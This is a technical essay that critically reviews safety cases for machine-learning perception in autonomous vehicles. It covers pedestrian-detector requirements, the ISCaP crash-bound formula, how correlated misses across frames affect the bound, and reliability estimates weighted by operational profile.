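*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the requirement that a self-driving car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. It turns this into requirements on the car's pedestrian detector for daylight driving on British roads. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify everyone on or close to it. It must not miss anyone in more than one frame in five, and it must place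 people within 50 cm of their actual position.

The 50 metres is the distance at which the car must decide to stop. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows a car by about 20 km/h each second, and say that a car travelling at 60 km/h then needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, it would stop in three seconds, after 25 metres. The other 25 metres could allow for a 1.5-second delay before braking, or for braking half as hard, but they give neither explanation. The distance may well be sensible, but the published calculation doesn't support it.

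The 50 cm tolerance rests on a cited assessment that it leaves a sufficient safety margin. Whether it does depends on another rule, under which the car treats anyone within one metre of the crossing as intending to cross and anyone further away as not intending to. If someone is standing 60 cm from the crossing and the detector places them 50 cm too far out, they appear to be 1.1 metres away. The car then doesn't stop, even though the detector has met its requirement and the planner has followed its rule. Widening the zone to 1.5 metres would solve the problem, but the car would also make more unnecessary stops.

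Gauerhof and colleagues derive requirements on the training data from the position requirement. The boxes that people draw around pedestrians must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. If a box left out an arm, a model could match the box and still be more than 50 cm out. The 10% limit controls sideways errors well, since it amounts to 5 cm for a person half a metre wide, but it controls distance errors much less well. If a car judged distance only from the height of the box, a box 10% too tall would put a pedestrian at 50 metres about 4.5 metres too close. The car in the study has a stereo camera, which can measure distance in other ways.

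Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of street videos, and compared the data and the detector with the requirements. The miss rate was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. JAAD's labels track each person from frame to frame, but the team had no software pipeline for using them to check the detector, so they couldn't test the limit of one miss in five directly. A detector that always stays within that limit can't miss more than 20% overall. The 29% is above that, but it is an average over a range of confidence thresholds, and a lower threshold would reduce the misses and add false alarms. Most of the pedestrians in the videos were also much closer than 50 metres, so the videos offer little evidence about detection at the distance that matters. The team concludes that JAAD alone is not sufficient for their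 requirements.

Borg and colleagues adopted the limit of one miss in five from Gauerhof and colleagues, but it means something different in their system, SMIRK, because the car travels further between frames. Gauerhof and colleagues justified the limit partly by noting that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so at 60 km/h their car travels about 0.6 metres between frames. SMIRK takes 10 images a second and drives at up to 70 km/h, so at top speed it travels 1.9 metres between frames.

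### A word without a complete specification

Even a well-chosen limit on missed pedestrians does not specify who counts as a pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what its explicit requirements cover. They consider it very hard to write even a credible set of concrete requirements for an open environment, let alone a complete set. Letting the training data fill the gap is convenient for common cases but provides little assurance about the rare ones that lead to accidents.

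Gauerhof and colleagues required their data to include a "sufficient" range of pedestrians. When they checked JAAD, they found children and a man pushing a buggy, but no people with disabilities, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella, even though they had the British climate in mind. The requirement was useful for finding gaps, but it didn't define when they could stop looking. Borg and colleagues replaced "sufficient" with more definite wording, such as "all types of pedestrians" in the operating domain. They could do this because their simulator's catalogue had only eight human figures. They also restricted the requirement to upright people, so SMIRK isn't designed to recognise someone sitting or lying in the road.

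One reply is that a car doesn't need a complete definition if it can err on the safe side. This works best where an unnecessary stop does little harm, as at a crossing, where the car brakes gently. Gauerhof and colleagues, for example, treat everyone near the crossing as about to cross. An emergency-braking system could brake for any solid object in its path, so it would never have to decide whether a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian. But it would also brake with full force for a traffic cone, and Borg and colleagues judged that ghost braking can be fatal.

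Developers can also list the variations that the detector must handle. Paterson and colleagues list six features for stop signs, each with three or four levels, which already gives 1,728 combinations. No such list is complete, but a reviewer can challenge a written list by pointing to a missing case, and the developers must answer that defeater. If the definition exists only in the training images, the reviewer has to search them to find what is missing. I expect a written list to reduce the gap but not close it, since the reviewer must still think of the missing case.

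### When every part meets its requirement

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), raises a more general objection to reasoning from a system's parts. She told the trade magazine *Control* that more and more accidents happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem lies in the system's design and the interaction of its components. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, a well-known example, probably crashed in 1999 because sensors in its legs produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still above the ground.

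A fault tree built only from component failures can omit such an event. SMIRK's construction worker is a similar, small-scale case. The detector detected him, the cage rejected an unfamiliar image as its designers intended, and the rule about anomalies prevented the system from reconsidering that rejection. The Uber car in Arizona likewise detected the woman it killed but never correctly predicted her path.

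Leveson's own method, STAMP, also derives requirements from hazards, so her objection is not an argument against doing so. As the blog post *System safety engineering* (2014) explains, STAMP begins with safety constraints on the whole system, such as a maximum force with which the lander may hit the ground. Engineers then ask which controls keep the system within each constraint at all times. For a pedestrian detector, they would ask what the planner will do when a box is late, missing or misplaced, as well as how often that happens. The answers can become requirements on the sensor, the planner or the connection between them. In the crossing study, for example, the width of the zone would have to depend on the permitted position error.

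AMLAS allows for this. Hawkins and colleagues insist that safety assessment is not merely a top-down process, and that developers must report any new failure modes of the model to the engineers responsible for the system. They also require tests of the integrated system, but those tests reveal only the interactions they trigger. Borg and colleagues chose their 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a construction worker at long range or a fast car with a child ahead, would occur at least once. Such a set may well miss a hazard that arises only when three conditions coincide.

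## From missed detections in single frames to a crash rate

How often the car fails to react depends on both the detector's miss rate in single frames and how those misses combine over time. The stop-sign detector, for example, missed one sign in twenty in every frame. Salay and colleagues express this dependence as a formula in the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), their template for the argument linking the safety case for a whole self-driving car to the case for one detector.

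### Hazardous misperception patterns

A misperception is a frame in which the detector's output is wrong. Many misperceptions are harmless, and a single one rarely causes a crash, so Salay and colleagues work with hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern consists of a driving situation in which some wrong action would lead to a crash, and the sequences of misperceptions that would make the car take that action.

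Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The wrong action is to turn when another car is too close. The detector could cause this by missing the oncoming car for several frames, or by getting its position wrong in several frames so that the tracker miscalculates its speed. Engineers use physics and simulation to find out which sequences of errors are long or severe enough to cause the wrong turn. Testers then only have to measure how often the detector makes the errors that make up those sequences.

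### The formula

For each pattern, Salay and colleagues multiply three probabilities. They add up the products and then add a remainder:

crash bound = R + Σ (over all patterns) c × m × e

- *e* is the exposure, the probability that a randomly chosen frame of driving comes at the end of the situation in question.
- *m* is the pattern rate, the probability that the detector produces a hazardous sequence in that situation.
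- *c* is the probability that the situation ends in a crash if the detector has produced such a sequence.
- *R* covers crashes from misperceptions that no pattern describes.

The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability and doesn't require independence, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The addition works if the patterns don't overlap, so the engineers treat any overlap between two patterns as a separate pattern. For each pattern, they also need to claim that misperceptions never cause a crash in this situation without one of the listed sequences. Salay and colleagues suggest supporting this claim with fault trees and with simulations of randomly chosen drives, in which every crash should contain a listed sequence.

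*R* is the hardest term to support. Salay and colleagues would take it from the hazard analysis for the whole car. One possible source is a list of pre-crash scenarios from the American road-safety agency NHTSA, which accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. They point out that using this list means treating human crashes as a guide to crashes by self-driving cars. That is especially doubtful for perception, since an automated car may brake hard for an object that isn't there, which people hardly ever do. The remaining 0.6% is a share of crashes, so developers would have to multiply it by a crash rate before adding it to the other terms.

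The pattern rate usually varies with rain, light, and the colour and shape of objects. Salay and colleagues call these perception-only conditions, because they affect what the detector finds without changing how the car has to drive. They split the pattern rate accordingly:

m = Σ (over all conditions) (pattern rate in the condition) × (share of situations with the condition)

Weather records or car sales figures can supply some of the shares, but not always directly. For example, rain makes poor visibility more common when the road is slippery. Everything that fits no special condition goes into a "nominal" group, which Salay and colleagues accept may contain further difficult cases.

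A detector works on single frames, so one more step has to turn its error rate per frame into the probability of a hazardous sequence. Salay and colleagues call the formula for this step the linking expression and allow a different one for each condition. The error rate that goes into it is what they call a risk-aware metric. Developers take test frames from the right situation and condition, and count the share in which the detector makes an error that belongs to the pattern. (The formula printed in the paper counts the frames without such an error, but the text and the worked example count the frames with one.)

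### A stopped car ahead

The worked example uses PointPillars, a detector for lidar data, in a car that drives at up to 40 km/h. The operating domain matches KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. Salay and colleagues analyse one pattern, in which another car has stopped ahead and the detector misses it for long enough to interrupt the braking.

At 40 km/h, the car has to start braking about 35 metres from the obstacle to stop comfortably 4 metres short of it. Braking takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames at 10 frames a second. If the car stops braking at the worst moment and accelerates instead, a crash becomes unavoidable after 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames. The tracker drops an object only after 9 consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames before a crash becomes unavoidable.

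Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses out of 55, in any order. This is cautious, since scattered misses never make the tracker drop the car. They also set *c* to 1, so every occurrence of the pattern counts as a crash. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the probability of the pattern is

Σ (from k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) p^k (1 − p)^(55 − k),

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55. An earlier version of the sum in the same paper starts at 1. That would give the probability of at least one miss, which is about 98%, but the results come from the correct sum.

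The only special condition in the example is a crowded scene, with more than 10 objects within 40 metres. For each miss rate, Salay and colleagues use the upper end of a 99% confidence interval.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Approaches with at least 14 misses, per million | 11.5 | 2,060 |
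| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the pattern rate, per million approaches | 11.2 | 88.6 |

The pattern rate is therefore at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car at every intersection and that intersections are 500 metres apart. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 0.0022. Multiplying the pattern rate by the exposure gives 2.2 × 10^−7 crashes per frame, plus *R*, which they do not estimate because they analysed only one pattern.

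The figure of 14 misses depends on this particular car's hardest braking, which is only 2.86 metres per second squared. At 7, the same physics would allow an interruption of about 0.9 seconds, and a crash would take 18 misses. The figure also assumes that the tracker is already following the stopped car when braking should begin. If the detector hasn't found the stopped car by then, there is no track to bridge the gap, and after about 12 missed frames the approaching car can no longer stop in time. This is a defeater for the side claim that no crash occurs with fewer than 14 misses in the approach. It adds little to the bound if misses are independent, but it matters if the detector tends to find stopped cars late.

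### From frames to hours

Salay and colleagues don't convert their probability of 2.2 × 10^−7 into an hourly crash rate, but the detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so even a small probability per frame can add up. At 40 km/h, the car makes 80 approaches an hour, each with a crash probability of up to 1 in 10,000, which gives an upper bound of about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours. That is roughly 320 per million miles, compared with human crash rates of between 2 and 5 cited in the Dstl templates. The true rate may be far lower, since many of the assumptions are cautious, but a developer couldn't use this result to argue that the car is safe.

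About 89% of the pattern-rate bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars there than in normal scenes. This is because the crowded test set has only 67 frames, so its confidence interval is wide, and the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with the miss rate. If Salay and colleagues had tested the same detector on 1,479 crowded frames and again found a miss rate of 4.5%, the bound would have fallen from 100 to about 11 per million approaches. In this example, the cheapest way to improve the safety case is to collect more lidar scans of busy streets.

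The small sample also makes the confidence intervals unreliable. A miss rate of 4.5% in 67 frames means 3 misses, which is too few for the approximation that Salay and colleagues use. They consider it adequate for more than 30 frames, but its accuracy also depends on the number of misses. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 15% for crowded scenes, not 11%. This raises the bound on the pattern rate to about 1,600 per million approaches, 16 times the published figure, and the bound on crashes to about one every eight hours.

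Even the exact calculation relies on the test frames being independent. If all three misses were of the same car, we would learn something about that car but very little about crowded scenes in general.

### Misses that persist

Salay and colleagues say that their independence assumption is appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every frame. They propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars as future work, but don't calculate how much the result could change.

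Suppose that whenever the detector misses a car in one frame, it misses that car in all 55. The probability of the pattern would then be the miss rate averaged over normal and crowded scenes. That is about 0.07, which is 700 times the published figure.

Some arrangements of misses are worse than all-or-nothing. In a normal approach of 55 frames, the detector misses the car in up to 6.7% of frames, or 3.7 frames, on average. Since 14 misses are enough for the pattern, the worst arrangement puts exactly 14 misses into some approaches and none into the rest. Then 26% of normal approaches could contain the pattern, and the average for all scenes is 27%.

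| How misses in successive frames are related | Upper limit on the pattern rate, per approach | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| One miss means that all frames are misses | 0.07 | 5.6 |
| The worst arrangement possible | 0.27 | 22 |

All three rows fit the same test results, because the test measured only the share of frames with a miss. To choose among them, developers need to know how misses are spread across consecutive frames.

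Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, studied this on KITTI, the dataset that Salay and colleagues used, and describe detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". Their tracker treats each vehicle as either detectable or undetectable at any given moment, and assumes that this state tends to carry over to the next frame. In one example, a lidar detector lost a distant car for three frames. A tracker that assumed independent misses, at a rate of 5%, would calculate only an 11% chance that the car was still there, while one that assumed persistent misses would calculate 87.5%. The independence assumption can therefore cause harm in the tracker as well as in the safety case, because the tracker may drop a car that is still on the road ahead.

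The lidar result does not hold if misses are even moderately persistent. If the miss rate in normal scenes is still 6.7% but a missed car stays missed for two frames on average, the chance of 14 consecutive misses in one approach is about 1 in 5,700. That is 15 times the published figure for normal scenes, even though that figure also included scattered misses. If misses last five frames on average, the chance is about 3%.

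Motro and Ghosh found that modelling persistent misses raised the tracking score only from 86.4 to 86.6 with their strongest lidar detector. This is weak evidence that misses are independent, because their tracker already allowed for vehicles hidden behind others, which removes one common cause of long gaps. Their test also covered only 281 vehicles. Even if the detector had found all 281 at some point, up to 1% of all vehicles could still be permanently invisible to it (at 95% confidence). In the lidar example, one invisible car in 10,000 is enough to double the pattern rate.

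More recent detectors can also miss an object for many consecutive frames. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, describe a car almost directly ahead, in the same lane, that a detector combining lidar and camera missed for about 16 seconds. At the dataset's 10 frames a second, that is roughly 160 misses in a row. The detector missed 44% of cars in the dataset overall, so if misses were independent, the probability of such a run would be around 10^−57.

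Some of these gaps may be less serious than they look. Kaul and colleagues count a car as missed if no reported box has its centre within 2 metres of the car's true centre. A car reported 2.1 metres from its true position therefore counts as missed, although a planner might still brake in time.

### Bounds that don't need independence

One way to deal with unknown dependence is to assume the worst. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) did this before ISCaP, for a much simpler car, in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. Their car drives at constant speed along a straight road with occasional stationary obstacles, and brakes fully as soon as its estimated distance to the nearest obstacle falls below a threshold. On each approach, the perception system produces several estimates while there is still time to stop, and the car crashes only if all of them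 are too long to trigger braking.

The probability that all the estimates are too long can't exceed the probability for any one of them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore use the estimate that is least likely to be wrong, and give the system no credit for the others:

crashes per km ≤ (obstacles per km) × (smallest probability of a wrong estimate)

If the car meets less than one obstacle per 100 km and the best estimate is wrong in less than one in 1,000 approaches, the car crashes less than once per 100,000 km. The evidence for the two rates can come from different sources, such as road statistics and sensor tests. If each claim holds with 95% confidence, the bound on the crash rate holds with at least 90% confidence.

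They calculated how much data this would take for a target ten times stricter, at 90% confidence. If the true obstacle rate and error rate were half the permitted ones, developers would need about 16,000 sensor trials and 26,500 km of road observations. Both are feasible, but the sensor has to reach the required error rate in a single frame. PointPillars has a miss rate of about 5%, which is 50 times a limit of 1 in 1,000. It might do better in the nearest frames, which are the ones that matter here, but the lidar example doesn't report miss rates by distance.

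Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume independent errors only to prove that a car is *unsafe*. The assumption is optimistic, because real errors in neighbouring frames probably tend to occur together. A car that fails its target even on this assumption would therefore also fail with real errors. In the earlier red-light example, the two arguments show only that the probability of missing a light altogether is between 2 in a billion billion and 13%, a range that includes almost any realistic target.

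The method has other limits, most of which the paper states. Its model treats false alarms as harmless and has no tracker. The paper also accepts that for a system whose workings nobody understands, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a rare combination of conditions. The formula doesn't carry over directly to ISCaP's stopped-car pattern, because it applies when one good frame is enough to prevent a crash. In ISCaP's pattern, 14 bad frames out of 55 are enough to cause one, which is why the worst case there was 27% and not 7%.

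The other way to avoid the problem is to stop counting frames. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives without supervision in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They multiply much the same factors as ISCaP:

injuries per hour = (situations per hour) × (probability of hazardous behaviour) × (probability of a collision) × (probability of an injury)

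In their examples, though, a sensor fails when it doesn't detect a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Each such encounter counts as one failure, however many frames it involved, so nobody has to know how the misses in those frames are related.

The drawback is that each encounter provides only one observation instead of 55. Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probability as (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2). After 1,000 encounters without a failure, this gives about 1 in 1,000. To reach ISCaP's 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 10,000 encounters without a failure, and 30,000 to claim it with 95% confidence. For rare situations, Werling and colleagues propose re-enacting the encounter on a test track, with speeds, angles and distances drawn from data on customers' cars. They also reduce the amount of data needed by combining several sensors, which requires an assumption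 about whether the sensors fail together.

The BMW framework also covers a case that ISCaP leaves to future work. ISCaP counts how often a situation arises, which suits a stopped car ahead. For a situation that lasts, such as following a lorry for half an hour, it makes more sense to multiply the share of driving time spent in it by a failure rate per hour, and Werling and colleagues give a second formula that does this. They consider such calculations necessary because the standards don't supply them. In their view, ISO 21448 calls for breaking a risk target for the vehicle down into component targets but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in road vehicles, takes those component targets as given.

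### The same case with a camera

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies ISCaP to the stopped-car pattern again, this time with YOLOv5 and camera images from BDD100K, a large collection of street scenes. A learned set of rules sorts the images into ten groups by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. The detector was unreliable in two of the groups, so the team excludes them from the operating domain. This makes the perception conditions easier to justify than in the lidar example, where Salay and colleagues simply expected crowded scenes to be harder.

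The team keeps the assumption that a crash takes 14 misses but skips the step from frames to sequences, multiplying the 23% single-frame miss rate directly by the exposure. This gives 5.1 × 10^−4 crashes per frame, about 2,300 times the lidar figure.

At a miss rate of 23%, 14 misses in an approach aren't rarer than a miss in a single frame, so leaving out the step isn't necessarily cautious. An approach of 55 frames would contain about 13 misses on average, and if they were independent, the probability of at least 14 would be 40%. Most of those misses would be scattered and harmless, so 40% is far too high as an estimate of crashes. ISCaP's simplifications therefore suit a good detector much better than a poor one. With a detector this poor, developers can't treat any 14 misses as a crash and would have to simulate which sequences make the tracker lose the car.

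The team also tested the detector on further images from within the permitted conditions, and expected the share with hazardous misses to stay below the bound. The detector made a hazardous miss in roughly 0.5% of the images, about ten times the bound. The comparison is loose because the images don't come from a continuous drive with a stopped car every 500 metres, but the result is still a reason not to treat the bound as a guarantee.

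### Which errors to count

Unlike recall, ISCaP's risk-aware metric for the stopped-car pattern counts only misses of the vehicle directly ahead, so a detector could miss every parked car in the street and its score would not change. Each pattern and condition has its own metric, and the same miss can count in one but not in another.

The disadvantage is that developers must first work out the patterns. Several groups have looked for more general scores that need less analysis. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. For a stationary object at distance *d*, a closing speed *v* and a reaction time *t*, the required braking is

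v² / (2 × (d − v × t)).

A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 1.9 metres per second squared to avoid hitting a missed object 30 metres ahead, which Kaul and colleagues class as safe. If the object is 15 metres ahead, the car must brake at 4.2 metres per second squared, which they class as critical. They rate each missed object by the hardest braking required while it was missed. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, between 70% and 84% of missed objects never required more than gentle braking.

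Adding up the unnecessary braking that false alarms cause over time, instead of counting the false alarms, can reverse a comparison between detectors. One system produced about 36,000 phantom cars on nuScenes and another about 40,000, but the first system's phantoms caused about 50% more total loss of speed because they lasted longer or demanded more braking.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines errors in detecting objects with errors in detecting lanes, because the two can make each other worse. In simulated accidents, its score identified safety-critical errors that precision and recall had missed. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a score that penalises a bounding box for failing to cover the side of an obstacle that faces the car. A box that falls slightly short of the near end of a lorry could make the car stop too late, while the same error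 at the far end does no harm.

These scores help developers decide which errors to fix first. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* similarly ranks driving situations by priority, with fast driving on the open road first and slow driving there last. But a severity score doesn't give a crash rate, because it doesn't account for exposure or how the rest of the car responds.

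The result also depends heavily on which objects count as being in the car's way. Kaul and colleagues first used a broad filter, which kept any object the car could conceivably hit within five seconds. This filter ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars rated critical or worse under it were not in the car's path. With a stricter filter, which predicts a single path for each vehicle, the number of missed objects that received a score fell from 12,446 to 303, but this filter can overlook a collision that happens because someone changes course. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding failures that deserve a closer look, not for certifying a car as safe.

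## Whether test results hold in the conditions of use

The crash bound for the lidar detector relies on error rates from scans of Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight, so it doesn't cover the same car in November. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the inputs it meets in use. The mix of conditions may differ, for instance because the car drives at night more often than the test set suggests, and developers can correct for this by reweighting their results. The detector may also behave differently within a condition, for instance because heavy winter coats look unlike anything in the training data, and then developers need new tests.

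### One detector, several failure rates

The operational profile gives the probability of each possible input in actual use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to define the probability of misclassification per random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

The integral runs over all possible inputs *x*. I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the probability density of *x* in use. The model's users and surroundings determine Op, so the failure rate can change even if the model stays the same.

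As an invented example, suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 25% at night.

| Where the pedestrians come from | Share met at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 40% | 13% |
| School bus | 5% | 6% |
| Night taxi | 90% | 23% |

All three rows describe the same detector, and the first gives the 87% recall. The weights are shares of pedestrians, not of driving time. If a car spends half its driving hours at night but meets four times as many pedestrians per hour by day, it meets only 20% of its pedestrians at night. The detector's miss rate is then 9%, whereas weighting by hours would give 15%.

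### Weighting small regions of the input space

Two conditions are easy to weight, but a detector's failures can depend on much finer differences. Tiny changes to an input can change a neural network's answer, and an input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers who look for such examples while ignoring the operational profile may waste their budget on inputs that rarely occur.

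Dong and colleagues combine the two kinds of information, extending a method from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability that an input in use falls into each cell.
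3. Estimate the model's failure rate in each cell by trying random inputs from it.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the products.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from the transport company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the model must give it one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. In the data, points with different labels are at least about 0.004 apart, so they divide the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. For the second step they use kernel density estimation, which places a small hump of probability on every data point and adds up the humps.

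They also tried two other synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense. The last column below is recalculated because their printed limits are too low. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the printed limits add 1.96 times the variance, which is much smaller. For the Siemens data, the printed limit is 0.0049, but the formula gives about 0.009.

| Dataset | Test error | Average failure rate of cells | Weighted by profile | 97.5% upper limit, recalculated |
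|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.009 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.016 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.008 |

In the Siemens example, weighting raises the failure rate by about 64%. The model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels. This boundary runs through the middle of the square, where most of the points also lie. In the sparse dataset the points are spread more evenly, so the weights make little difference.

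It is harder to explain why the test error is nearly four times the weighted estimate for the Siemens data and nearly ten times for the sparse data. The method assumes that the data represent the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error is already an estimate of λ, and the two figures should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues take the low failure rate in the cells as a sign that the model is robust.

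A less reassuring explanation is that many cells contain no data point, so nobody knows their correct label. For these cells, Dong and colleagues use the label that the model predicts most often. If the model gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the method treats that label as correct and estimates the cell's failure rate as zero. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data, though chance may contribute if the test sets were small. A cautious developer would put the test error in the safety case.

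### From points to images

Each image in Dong and colleagues' main case study consists of 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels in three colours), so there are too many cells to list. The researchers therefore train an autoencoder to compress each image to eight numbers, and they estimate the probability density of those eight numbers. They then test the model in a random sample of cells around images from the dataset.

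On CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, this method and the ordinary test error rank two models in opposite orders. Developers trained one model in the ordinary way and the other on deliberately altered images, which is called adversarial training.

| Training | Test error | Estimated misclassification per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

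Which model is better in use depends on the inputs it receives. The 31.5% is based on the assumption that every pixel may shift by up to a tenth of its full range and that all such shifts are equally likely. That might describe a noisy camera sensor, but fog lowers the contrast of neighbouring pixels together and hides distant objects more than near ones. A low failure rate under random noise is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in fog.

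The density estimate is also doubtful. Even with eight numbers per image, dividing each into ten ranges gives 100 million boxes, nearly all of them empty in any realistic dataset. The compression may also discard information that matters. Dong and colleagues report that their autoencoder preserves the objects' essential features and blurs "the less important background". But a clear image and a murky one could then get nearly the same eight numbers and the same weight, even if murky water makes the detector fail.

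Developers can avoid density estimation by drawing a random sample of inputs from actual use and having people label them. The share of errors then estimates λ directly, and about 3,000 independent inputs without an error would support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Dong and colleagues checked their method against 100,000 random samples on a medical decision tool with only 11 input variables, and the estimates matched. That supports the arithmetic for small problems, but not the density estimates for images. An advantage of their method is that it needs only unlabelled images to estimate the profile, and these are easy to collect.

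### The underwater vehicle

In the main case study, a simulated underwater vehicle inspects equipment such as pipelines and then docks by itself. A YOLOv3 model detects six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The mission has four safety and performance goals: find every object due for inspection, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance from the equipment and dock reliably.

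The team used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find out how the detector could prevent these goals from being met. In a HAZOP, experts go through each flow of data in the system and ask what would happen if it were missing, late or wrong. The team listed misclassification as the cause of a wrong value passing from the detector to the path planner, and erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection as possible consequences. The countermeasures include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier, and staying as far away as possible when in doubt.

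Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended this study to the way developers build the detector. They traced low accuracy to mistakes in labelling, for example, and proposed separate checks on the labels. They also found hazards that can occur without any misclassification, so a low misclassification rate doesn't prevent them. If the camera briefly sends no data, the vehicle may take no action and drift with the current.

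Dong and colleagues then arranged the results in a fault tree. In one path, misclassifying an object leads through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance.

The tree shows how a classifier error could endanger the mission, but the case study doesn't use it to set a limit on how often such errors are acceptable, because no tolerable probability is given for the event at the top. Dong and colleagues suggest basing that probability on the safety record of human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but fear that too little data exists. Zhao's slides *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES* (2021) leave the tolerable probability to regulators and standards.

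With invented figures, the missing calculation could go as follows. Suppose operators accept the loss of a safe distance in one mission in 1,000 and allot half of that to misclassification. If each mission involves six objects and one misclassification in ten brings the vehicle too close, the classifier may misclassify at most

0.0005 / (6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.00083

of the objects, or about 1 in 1,200. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 independent objects without an error, or 600 missions. The one-in-ten figure matters as much as the classifier's own error rate, and it depends on the path planner and the acoustic guidance.

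The resulting component claim is that λ is at most the limit from the fault tree, with a stated confidence. An input here means the first image in which an object is large enough to count as visible. This largely avoids dependence between successive frames, but developers then need a profile of what objects look like when they first appear, usually small and far away, rather than of the average recorded image.

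Dong and colleagues plot the vehicle's misclassification probability instead of tabulating it. The operational profile is fairly flat, so weighting changes little, and adversarial training lowers the estimate. The detector's average precision, which they do tabulate, moved in the other direction:

| Object | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gas tank | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Oil barrel | 0.84 | 0.83 |
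| Docking cage | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Mean of all six | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Someone who looked only at λ would choose the adversarially trained detector, although it is much worse at detecting the docking cage. An object detector must also locate objects, detect them in time and track them, and the danger of coming too close depends on all three functions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that these functions are needed but leave the claims about them for future work.

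In a second case study, a real ground vehicle had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut the average precision for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52, and this time Dong and colleagues warn that such training may reduce overall reliability.

### What the estimate takes for granted

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions:

1. Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, and the data are sufficient to estimate that distance.
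2. The dataset represents the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct label.
4. The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. Inputs are evenly distributed within each cell.
6. The estimates of the cells' failure rates and probabilities are independent.
7. For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of the cells.

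The assumption that the data reflect the conditions of use is probably the hardest to defend. Dong and colleagues say that it often fails, because developers collect balanced training data so that the model learns rare classes too. In the case study they also removed all images that contained more than one kind of object, although a vehicle inspecting an offshore site will probably see several at once. All the images came from a simulator, so the profile estimated from them describes conditions in the simulator. They suggest that developers can reweight the data using expert knowledge, records from similar products and generated images. That may work for known differences, such as the proportion of barrels to pipes, but it can't show what a camera would record in water that nobody has visited.

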